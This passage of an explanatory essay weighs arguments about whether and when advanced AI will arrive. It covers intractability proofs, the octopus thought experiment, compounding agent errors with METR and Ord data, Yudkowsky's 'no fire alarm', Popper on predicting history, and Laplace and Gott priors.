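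Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the puzzle's examples, treating *x* as a situation and *y* as a behaviour, run it several times and test the best resulting program on fresh examples. If that program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Since nobody can do that, no such method can exist.

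Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They suggest that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the argument uses D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Ingenia, but the proof requires her method to work on *any* distribution that a fast program can sample from, including ones unrelated to people. Her method could fail completely on the puzzle's examples and still do her job. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and cryptographers rely on functions whose outputs look patternless.

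To show that the proof was flawed, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The same proof then implies that learning to label the photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and her colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a low target. Those idealisations make her task easier, but replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary distribution may make it much harder, so the result isn't a lower bound.

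To repair the proof, someone would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and prove that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn from photographs easily because their design suits the structure of images. Someone could instead argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so records of their behaviour must include some unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts this too, because people do long calculations on paper, and learning gets easier if the training data include the intermediate steps. He claims to have shown only that this proof fails, not that AGI is learnable.

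In his 2026 taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an objection to intractability arguments in general. If no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, then either its appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely or the standard assumptions about intractability are false. Because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe, such an unlikely event remains possible. Van Rooij's theorem in particular also avoids the objection, because it concerns learning from samples of behaviour and evolution didn't work that way.

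The theorem about arbitrary distributions still stands, but ImageNet refuted the step from arbitrary data to structured data twelve years before the paper appeared. Language models also predict unseen human text far better than chance. This can't contradict a theorem about how difficulty grows with *n*, but it does suggest that human behaviour isn't one of the hard cases. Besides, advanced AI doesn't have to behave like a person. It could prove a theorem in a way no human would have thought of.

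In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, neural networks with a single layer, can't represent certain functions. On a broader reading, they also argued that networks with more layers couldn't feasibly handle complex functions, but later networks did.

### The octopus

Even if a machine can learn a great deal from data, text may be the wrong kind of data. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across, usually about something outside language. On this view, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a system can't learn this relation from training text because the text contains expressions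 but no intents.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but "Cool idea, great job!" is good enough because A reads meaning into it. The octopus fails when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

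The story supports two claims. The first, which follows from the definition of meaning, is that a system with no connection to the world can't have learned how words relate to the world. The second, the one that matters for advanced AI, is a prediction that such a system will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

The prediction held up poorly. GPT-2 couldn't reliably complete "Three plus five equals", and Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was also beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings. GPT-3, released the same year, could do small sums. Guerzhoy thinks this may have falsified the claim, and notes that other researchers have since taught arithmetic to small language models. He also quotes a 2023 *New York Times* essay in which Noam Chomsky and two co-authors suggested that programs like ChatGPT might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning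 that John won't talk to anyone. Current models give sensible advice about bears and explain the sentence about John correctly.

Defenders can reply that current models differ from the octopus because developers also train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller left open that such additions could supply the missing connection. The reply is fair for the models of 2026, but it doesn't apply to the failed prediction about sums, because GPT-3 learned from text alone.

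In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), Guerzhoy recommends that students work through the natural counter-arguments. His own, as he summarises it in *Barriers*, draws on the history of physics. Whether a learner can work out how physical processes behave depends on its inductive biases and on what the universe is like, so evidence from our universe is relevant. The same goes for text. It turned out to contain so much perhaps because what people write about bears, for example, depends partly on how bears behave. A program that has to predict millions of such sentences may do best by building a rough model of bears, but nobody can tell by reasoning alone how far this will go.

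Later systems have therefore refuted the octopus argument's clearest prediction, but not its conceptual claim. Someone who defines understanding as Bender and Koller do can still deny that a text-only model understands anything, even if it can perform the tasks.

### Compounding errors

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In talks in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this way of writing dooms such models. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course. Then the chance that *n* steps all succeed is

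P = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, this comes to 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. The argument assumes that *e* stays the same, that errors are independent, and that nothing can repair a mistake.

If *e* falls, the feasible length rises in proportion. The number of steps with an even chance of success is about 0.69/*e*, so cutting *e* from 1% to 0.1% raises that number from 69 to 693. At 0.01%, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. The formula gives the reliability each step needs for a task of a given length, but it sets no maximum length.

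The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all tasks and fails at 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 50% of the 1,000-step tasks instead of 0.004%.

Repairing errors makes the largest difference. If the model notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, the effective *e* falls to a tenth. Checking partway through also helps. Suppose the 1,000-step task with *e* = 0.01, which almost always fails without checks, is divided into ten blocks of 100 steps, with a reliable test after each block and up to ten attempts to pass it. Each attempt at a block has a 37% chance of success, so the model almost always passes a block within ten attempts and completes the whole task about 90% of the time. This takes roughly 2,700 steps instead of 1,000.

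Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, provides a good test of the formula. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions. METR had tested them on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and rated each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Ord found that the results fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent therefore has a half-life, so one with a 50% chance of completing an hour-long task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one.

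A constant failure rate also predicts how long tasks can be at success rates other than 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. A constant failure rate implies 80% success at 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error. For 99% success, the tasks would have to take less than a minute.

So in early 2025 something close to LeCun's formula described individual agents quite well. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the length of task that successive agents could complete was doubling every seven months, which in this model means that the failure rate, *e*, was halving in the same time.

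Models were also getting better at recovering from mistakes. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and saw newer models adapting to their mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. People still seemed to cope better with long tasks. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%.

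Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one extra parameter:

P(success at length *t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. On a task ten times as long as the one an agent completes half the time, *k* = 0.6 implies 6% success, compared with 0.1% under a constant rate. On a task a tenth as long, however, it implies 84% success, compared with 93% under a constant rate.

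The failure rate may not actually fall during a task, which would weaken this objection to LeCun's argument. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the successes on long tasks come mostly from easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even if it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success curves like METR's are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises during a task. It also cites a finding that when METR ran the same agent on the same task repeatedly, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. The tasks evidently differ a lot in difficulty, much as in the example with two kinds of task.

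Zhao then ran four experiments in which two open models carried out a series of checkable steps. When he asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the same first steps every time. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. So *e* can depend on the size of the whole job, making long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports a failure rate that accelerates during long runs. In one test, performance collapsed within as few as sixteen self-directed steps.

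LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but later systems have refuted his premises that *e* is fixed and that mistakes can't be repaired, as well as his conclusion that the design can't manage long tasks. The Riemann proof is one such task, though a proof of that length is feasible only because software can reject the bad steps. Plenty of work has no such checker, and for that work nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability. Ord points out that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty.

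## Being sure of an event without knowing its date

Even if all of Chalmers's premises are true, advanced AI could be ten years away or two hundred. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that anyone who foresees a technology should expect this uncertainty about timing. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about the dangers of AI, they distinguish easy calls, such as predicting that smarter-than-human AI is coming, from hard calls, such as predicting the year.

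### Easy calls and hard calls

Their example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. A prediction that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years would have been extremely valuable, but he had no way of knowing that.

The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, was more hesitant about the bomb than this example suggests. It said that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certainly achievable soon, but that powerful bombs, though conceivable, were much less certain. Other experts were more doubtful, including Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident that year that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and ran the first one three years later. The choice between Szilard and Fermi looks easy mainly in hindsight, because anyone making it in 1939 would have had to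 judge the physics.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that most questions about the future depend on several facts at once, and ignorance of any one of them can make a prediction wrong, but a few outcomes hardly depend on the details. He believes "AGI eventually" is one of these, so he predicts it without knowing the design, the builder or the method. He writes that correctly predicting the timing of a new technology is "almost never done" until the technology is about two years away, and that people often fail even then.

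Outcomes like these are predictable because many routes lead to them. A commuter who can take a train, a bus or a taxi will almost certainly get to work, even if she doesn't yet know which of them is running. Her time of arrival depends on exactly the details she could ignore when she predicted that she would arrive. If the routes are independent and have probabilities of success *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

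P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If five independent routes each have a 40% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. For advanced AI, the routes might include larger versions of today's models, new learning algorithms and brain emulation.

But the routes to advanced AI aren't independent. A lasting worldwide ban would block most of them at once, and so would the obstacle that Landgrebe and Smith claim to have found. If there is a 20% chance that something blocks all five routes in the example, the 92% falls to 74%. Most of the disagreement about whether advanced AI will eventually arrive is about these shared obstacles, and adding more routes to the list doesn't remove them.

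People have also been sure of events that never came. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was outgrowing the food supply. His prediction would have looked safe, since it didn't depend on which harvest failed first. But Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and population control. Karl Marx thought socialist revolution was inevitable, but McDonough points out that Marx's books taught capitalists how to prevent it.

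Both of those forecasts failed because of new knowledge. But new knowledge should usually make a forecast that people will build something more likely to come true, because each discovery about brains or algorithms gives engineers another thing to try. One exception is that strong evidence that advanced AI would be dangerous might persuade governments to forbid it, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope.

### Popper on future knowledge

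Karl Popper, from whom Deutsch takes his account of explanation, thought that he could rule out forecasts of this kind by logic. He was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict its course, as Marx had tried to do. The argument, in the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, goes like this:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
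2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper concluded that no theory of history could ever do what theoretical physics does, and that historicism therefore collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise. Popper defends it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of how the internet would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper accepted that this wasn't a proof, but said he had a separate, formal one showing that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. According to *Why longtermism isn't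 an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he credited the technique to a personal communication from Turing in about 1950.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then nobody knows them yet. In the same way, a professor could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This doesn't establish that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that future discoveries will probably surprise us, but only as a good bet based on experience, not as a matter of logic. It also mentions a less direct reply, that people around 1900 predicted television without knowing how to make a television set.

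The television example suggests that Popper's argument applies to the content of a discovery, not to whether it will happen. It doesn't directly apply to dates either. Americans don't yet know each state's 2030 population, but they know roughly when they will learn it because they know the method, which is to count people. No comparable method exists for having a new idea, so the most anyone can do to estimate when one will arrive is look at how often similar ideas have turned up.

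Whether Popper's argument rules out predicting when advanced AI will arrive depends on what is still missing. If engineers need only bigger computers and refinements of methods they already have, predicting the date is like predicting the date of the census results, though much less certain. If they need a new idea, as Deutsch believes, they can't tell from their computing power when someone will think of it. People who disagree about the date are often disagreeing about which of these is true.

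Popper would probably have been suspicious of "AGI eventually" too. In a passage that *Why longtermism isn't an idea* quotes, he describes historicists who admit they can't give the details or timing of a revolution, but think the importance of their forecast makes up for its vagueness. But he accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Chalmers's premises have roughly this form, because they apply only if nothing stops people from using their abilities.

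The same essay argues that long-range forecasts are reliable only when they depend on laws of nature, because laws hold everywhere and trends stop. Astronomers, for example, can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting advanced AI is harder than predicting the climate but not fundamentally different, since people can work out what would follow in either case if a trend continued. The argument that advanced AI will eventually arrive depends on physical laws for the claim that a thinking machine is possible, and on a long, persistent trend that could still stop for the claim that people will keep trying until they succeed.

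### No fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning that no clear sign will come when it is close. If he is right, people who cannot calculate the date cannot rely on such a sign instead.

He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If people in groups of three had behaved independently, someone should have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three of the eight groups. Each student apparently tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but Yudkowsky argues that it lets people leave without looking foolish, because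 each person knows that everyone else also knows there may be a fire.

Yudkowsky expected the signs of advanced AI to remain arguable until it arrived. An expert who can't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Fermi felt that way in 1939, as Wilbur Wright had two years before flying. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else will think the problem is further from a solution than it is. And researchers always find their own work difficult, because their employers pay them to do what is difficult at the time. Yudkowsky guessed that one graduate student could do in a week what the field had barely managed five years earlier.

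Impressive results are ambiguous too. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a computer can play excellent chess without much general ability. The tasks that AI masters early tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

Yudkowsky also had evidence that the experts who sounded confident had not worked out a forecast. At a conference where several well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked about the full automation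 of all occupations, and they gave an even chance within 121 years. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but question order may explain some of the gap, because the second group had first given dates for individual jobs and may have wanted to put "all occupations" later than any of them.

One reader of the essay offered a useful model, in which you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the one that succeeds, you expect to need 20 more. If each roll is a year, the chance of success within the next two years is always just under 10%, while the chance within a century is over 99%. You can therefore be nearly certain that the event will happen without ever thinking it likely in the next two years. However, the model assumes that the die has a 1 on it, which is what sceptics about "eventually" dispute. It also assumes that years of failure don't bring success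 any closer.

Another reader, who thought AI was further away than Yudkowsky did, replied that seeing no sign of it is still weak evidence that it isn't near. This must be right unless signs are equally likely whether or not AI is near. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that advanced AI is within two years, and that an outsider would have a 60% chance of noticing nothing decisive if it is and a 95% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.63, so seeing nothing decisive should lower the 20% to about 14%. Yudkowsky's examples support the view that the ratio is close to 1 for outsiders, but they are a handful of famous surprises. He grants that people also called powered flight decades away when it really was, and a few cases can't show how often each kind of forecast turns out right.

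Katja Grace (2021) disputed the comparison, pointing out that real fire alarms don't reliably get people out of buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where diners had been reluctant to leave. The usual explanation is that they didn't want to go without paying, though Grace wasn't sure how well supported it is. She argued that people mostly deal with dangers without any alarm, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people speak early and risk embarrassment. She agreed that the fear of looking scared slows this process, but thought it falls well short of stopping it.

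A critic of Grace replied that her observation makes the situation look worse. The critic argued that alarms are rare because someone has to build them, and that the response to COVID-19 showed how badly people coordinate without one.

Events since 2017 fit parts of both accounts. As Yudkowsky expected, experts still disagree about the date by decades, and no single result has settled the matter. But opinion has moved a long way without an alarm, which looks more like the gradual process Grace described. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have cut decades from their estimates, and the policy researcher Helen Toner has observed that people who call their own timelines long now often mean ten or twenty years.

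### Testing "eventually"

If advanced AI arrives, it will confirm any forecast that it would arrive eventually, but such a forecast may still be right if advanced AI hasn't arrived by 2100 or 2500. Only the end of research or a convincing proof that advanced AI is impossible could refute it.

Popper would have considered the missing date a weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that the more a theory rules out, the less probable it is and the more severely scientists can test it. "By 2035" rules out much more than "eventually", so it is more informative. Turing's forecast for the year 2000 was wrong, but because it had a date, people could see the error and learn from it.

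An untestable claim can still be true, and even obvious. No dry spell, however long, can refute the claim that it will rain in London again. People believe it because they know how rain forms and have seen plenty of it. The case that advanced AI will arrive is weaker because nobody has seen it happen, but it has the same structure, and people can examine its premises about brains, physics and research now.

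A forecaster can also attach a spread of dates to "eventually", so that her confidence falls as time passes without advanced AI. For example, she might be 90% sure that it will arrive, and think that, if it is coming, it has a 50% chance of arriving in each fifty-year period that begins without it. After fifty years without it, she should be 82% sure that it will ever come, and after two hundred, 36% sure. Someone who declines to give even a rough spread never has to lower the figure. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reasons for refusing to name a year, but those reasons don't excuse anyone from saying how surprising another fifty years without advanced AI would be.

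Marx expected the revolution to come first in the most advanced capitalist countries. When it came in Russia instead, McDonough writes, some Marxists explained that Lenin's genius had let the country skip a stage, even though their theory was supposed to explain history by impersonal economic forces. A forecaster who postpones the date of AGI every decade, with a new excuse each time, is doing something similar.

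### From the event to its consequences

Yudkowsky and Soares go straight from the uncertain date to a much stronger claim, that we know smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. Being sure that someone will build such an AI doesn't support this claim. Its arrival was easy to forecast because the forecast ignored who would build it, how and when, and the consequences may depend on those details. Szilard could foresee nuclear weapons, but he couldn't have predicted from physics that no country would use one in war after 1945.

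The economist Tyler Cowen holds an extreme form of this doubt. In a passage that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Cowen argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the consequences of AI either. Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%. All of these people expect very capable AI, so they must disagree about something other than whether it will arrive.

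Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that disaster is also an easy call, and they could be right if nearly every way of building such a machine ends badly. But showing this requires a separate argument about what goals such machines would have and whether people could control them. Critics of their book complain that it offers parables here instead of a testable theory.

### What ignorance of the date implies

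Alexander's "safe uncertainty fallacy" is the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He thinks people made this mistake about timelines for years, treating AGI as far away because nobody knew when it would come. He accuses Cowen of making the same mistake about AI's consequences.

To show what is wrong with it, Alexander imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody knows what will happen, and that wouldn't reassure anyone. It doesn't help to list a hundred things the aliens might want and give each a 1% chance, because the possibilities aren't equally likely, and a more inventive person could make any one of them look less probable by listing more. Looking for a base rate, meaning how often similar events have turned out badly, doesn't settle it either. A hundred or so major inventions have not wiped out humanity,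 but by Alexander's count, more intelligent species of early human have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

Historical examples also can't settle when advanced AI will arrive. Some technologies took far longer than enthusiasts promised, while others, such as Fermi's chain reaction, came sooner than experts expected, and the examples don't show which group advanced AI belongs to. "I can't see how anyone would do it" describes only what the speaker knows. It was equally true of most physicists in 1939 and of most people who doubted in 1965 that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the century.

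The opposite mistake is to treat "it could come at any time" as if it meant "soon". Good guessed 1978, and Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted human-level AI around 2010. Both dates have passed. Yudkowsky says that people have announced new technologies decades too early as well as too late. If nobody can tell whether a technology is two years away or fifty, as he argues, that is no more reason to expect it in two years than in fifty.

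Alexander's recommendation to give a probability of 50% to a statement about which you know nothing, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", doesn't work for dates. Someone who gives 50% to arrival by 2030 and 50% to arrival by 2040 has implied that there is no chance of arrival in between. To be consistent, they have to spread the probability over the years, and ignorance alone doesn't determine the shape of the spread.

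Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for acting soon on the stakes and on warning time. They say that AI might need another ten years or that a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and that people may never get a clearer warning. A 5% chance of catastrophe within three years can be a good reason to prepare now, even though it is 95% likely that no catastrophe will happen in that time. Even a distant date can justify starting early. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today.

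### Holding a wide spread of dates

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His forecast was for transformative AI, which he loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a stricter standard than advanced AI, and a system could meet one without the other.

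The first of Ord's two reasons is that well-informed people disagree so much. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. These aren't quite the same event, but the difference can't account for most of the gap. Someone who can't tell which of two forecasters is better placed to know should give some weight to both. If one forecaster puts the chance of arrival within five years at 80% and the other at 10%, equal weights give 45%.

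The second reason is that many forecasters have wide spreads, even those known for short timelines. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, with a tenth of the probability on either side. He gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later than that. Ord's own spread is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

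A single year is a bad summary of a forecast like that. Most people who hear "four years" from Kokotajlo will take it to mean between three and five, and will think he was wrong if advanced AI hasn't arrived by the sixth. Ord thinks a policymaker who concluded "you have no idea when it will happen" would have understood such a forecast better. He also suspects that some people who argue about timelines don't really disagree. One stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, another that it will more likely take ten or twenty, and both statements can fit the same forecast.

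Much of Ord's argument is about how to act given such a spread. An official might hear that the experts are uncertain and choose the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear up is no better, because it probably won't until the events have begun. He recommends hedging by giving some extra attention to early arrival, because people are least ready for it, without planning only for that case.

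The possibility that advanced AI arrives late needs separate plans. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, today's leading AI companies may have failed, and China may have caught up in making chips. Plans that depend on who is in charge now would be of little use by then, but slow projects would have had time to produce results. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much influence. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

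That last calculation depends heavily on the probability. One reader agreed with much of Ord's case but saw an even chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and he thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. At those odds, the book keeps only half its value. The reader also argued that work aimed at the near future is easier to target, and that most of it would remain useful if AI came later. So someone can agree with Ord that the spread should be broad and still disagree with him about nearly everything they should do.

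Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more basic objection in 2024, arguing that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from data on millions of earlier drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike partly from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or established theory, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. Doing well on ordinary forecasting questions doesn't show that a person's judgement is reliable on a question like this one. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones.

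They were objecting to forecasts of extinction, but much of the objection also applies to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Arrival forecasts have the advantage that their earliest dates can soon be checked, but one result is weak evidence. Kokotajlo puts the chance of arrival by 2028 at 27%. If an imaginary sceptic puts it at 5% and the year ends without such a system, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 0.95 / 0.73, or about 1.3, which is hardly enough to decide whom to trust.

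Ord would answer that governments can't avoid having a view, since doing nothing is sensible only if early arrival is unlikely. In practice, he and his critics could agree on a lot. Requiring companies to report serious accidents, for example, costs little and would be useful whether the chance of transformative AI within five years is 2% or 20%. The objection matters much more for expensive measures such as halting the training of large models, which might be worth the cost at 20% but not at 2%.

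## Estimating a date from almost no information

Ignorance alone doesn't determine how a forecaster should spread probability over the years, but mathematicians have proposed rules that require little additional information. Under the best-known of these, the chance of advanced AI by 2100 is about one half. That figure depends on a very optimistic assumption about how easy the problem looked at the start, and it changes a lot when forecasters replace that assumption.

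### Indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. It works well for a die because everyone lists the same six faces, but there is no agreed way to divide the future into possibilities. Someone who considers only "advanced AI by 2100" and "no advanced AI by 2100" would give arrival by 2100 a probability of 50%, while someone who lists arrival in the 21st century, the 22nd, the 23rd and "later or never" would give it 25%.

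An estimate made from almost no information also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a woman is sure that advanced AI is at least one year away and at most a hundred. If she treats every year as equally likely, she gives it a 9% chance of arriving within ten years. If she is unsure even of the order of magnitude, and treats "one to ten years" and "ten to a hundred" as equally likely, she gives it a 50% chance. Both assumptions could seem like reasonable ways to represent her ignorance of the date.

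### Laplace and Gott

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or 80% after three sunrises. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if the person had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without. Laplace still relied on indifference, but applied it to the unknown chance instead of to the outcome.

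To apply the rule to AGI, a forecaster counts the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build it. The field of AI began with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 such years. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, extends the calculation over sixteen years and gets a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

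The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at nearly the same rule from a different direction. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he treated it as a random moment in the wall's existence. There was a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half, in which case the wall would stand for between a third of its age and three times its age, or roughly 3 to 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. In general, if something has lasted *t* years, Gott's rule says that

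P(it ends within the next *x* years) = *x* / (*t* + *x*)

By the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed since the Dartmouth workshop without AGI. Gott's rule then gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives within another 70 years and a 51% chance that it arrives by 2100. Laplace's rule, counting each year as one trial, also gives 51% by 2100. The two agree because Laplace's rule approaches Gott's as the trials get shorter.

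A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's summary of his work, thought that Gott's reasoning should lead to earlier dates because people who wonder when AGI will come aren't spread evenly over time. If their number keeps doubling until AGI arrives, half of them live within the last doubling period, so a typical one should expect to live close to its arrival. But this argument requires treating oneself as a random draw from all such people, which philosophers dispute for the reasons given in the discussion of human evolution.

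Davidson doubts the basic inference that something which has lasted *Y* years will probably last about another *Y*. A building finished a month ago is unlikely to be gone in another month, because most buildings stand for decades. The inference works only when something has already lasted much longer than people expected.

### Davidson's four inputs

Tom Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. By AGI he means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is close to advanced AI. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual updates on how much AI research is being done and whether AGI exists yet, and he asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. This person knows nothing about what AI systems can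 do but knows how long other ambitious projects have taken. Davidson calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior.

Davidson's method has four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, which is the chance, judged before anyone has tried, that the first attempt succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at one half. Davidson points out that, with one-year trials, the people at Dartmouth should then have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month, because the first trial gets 50% however short it is. Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-trial probability to suit the length of the trial.

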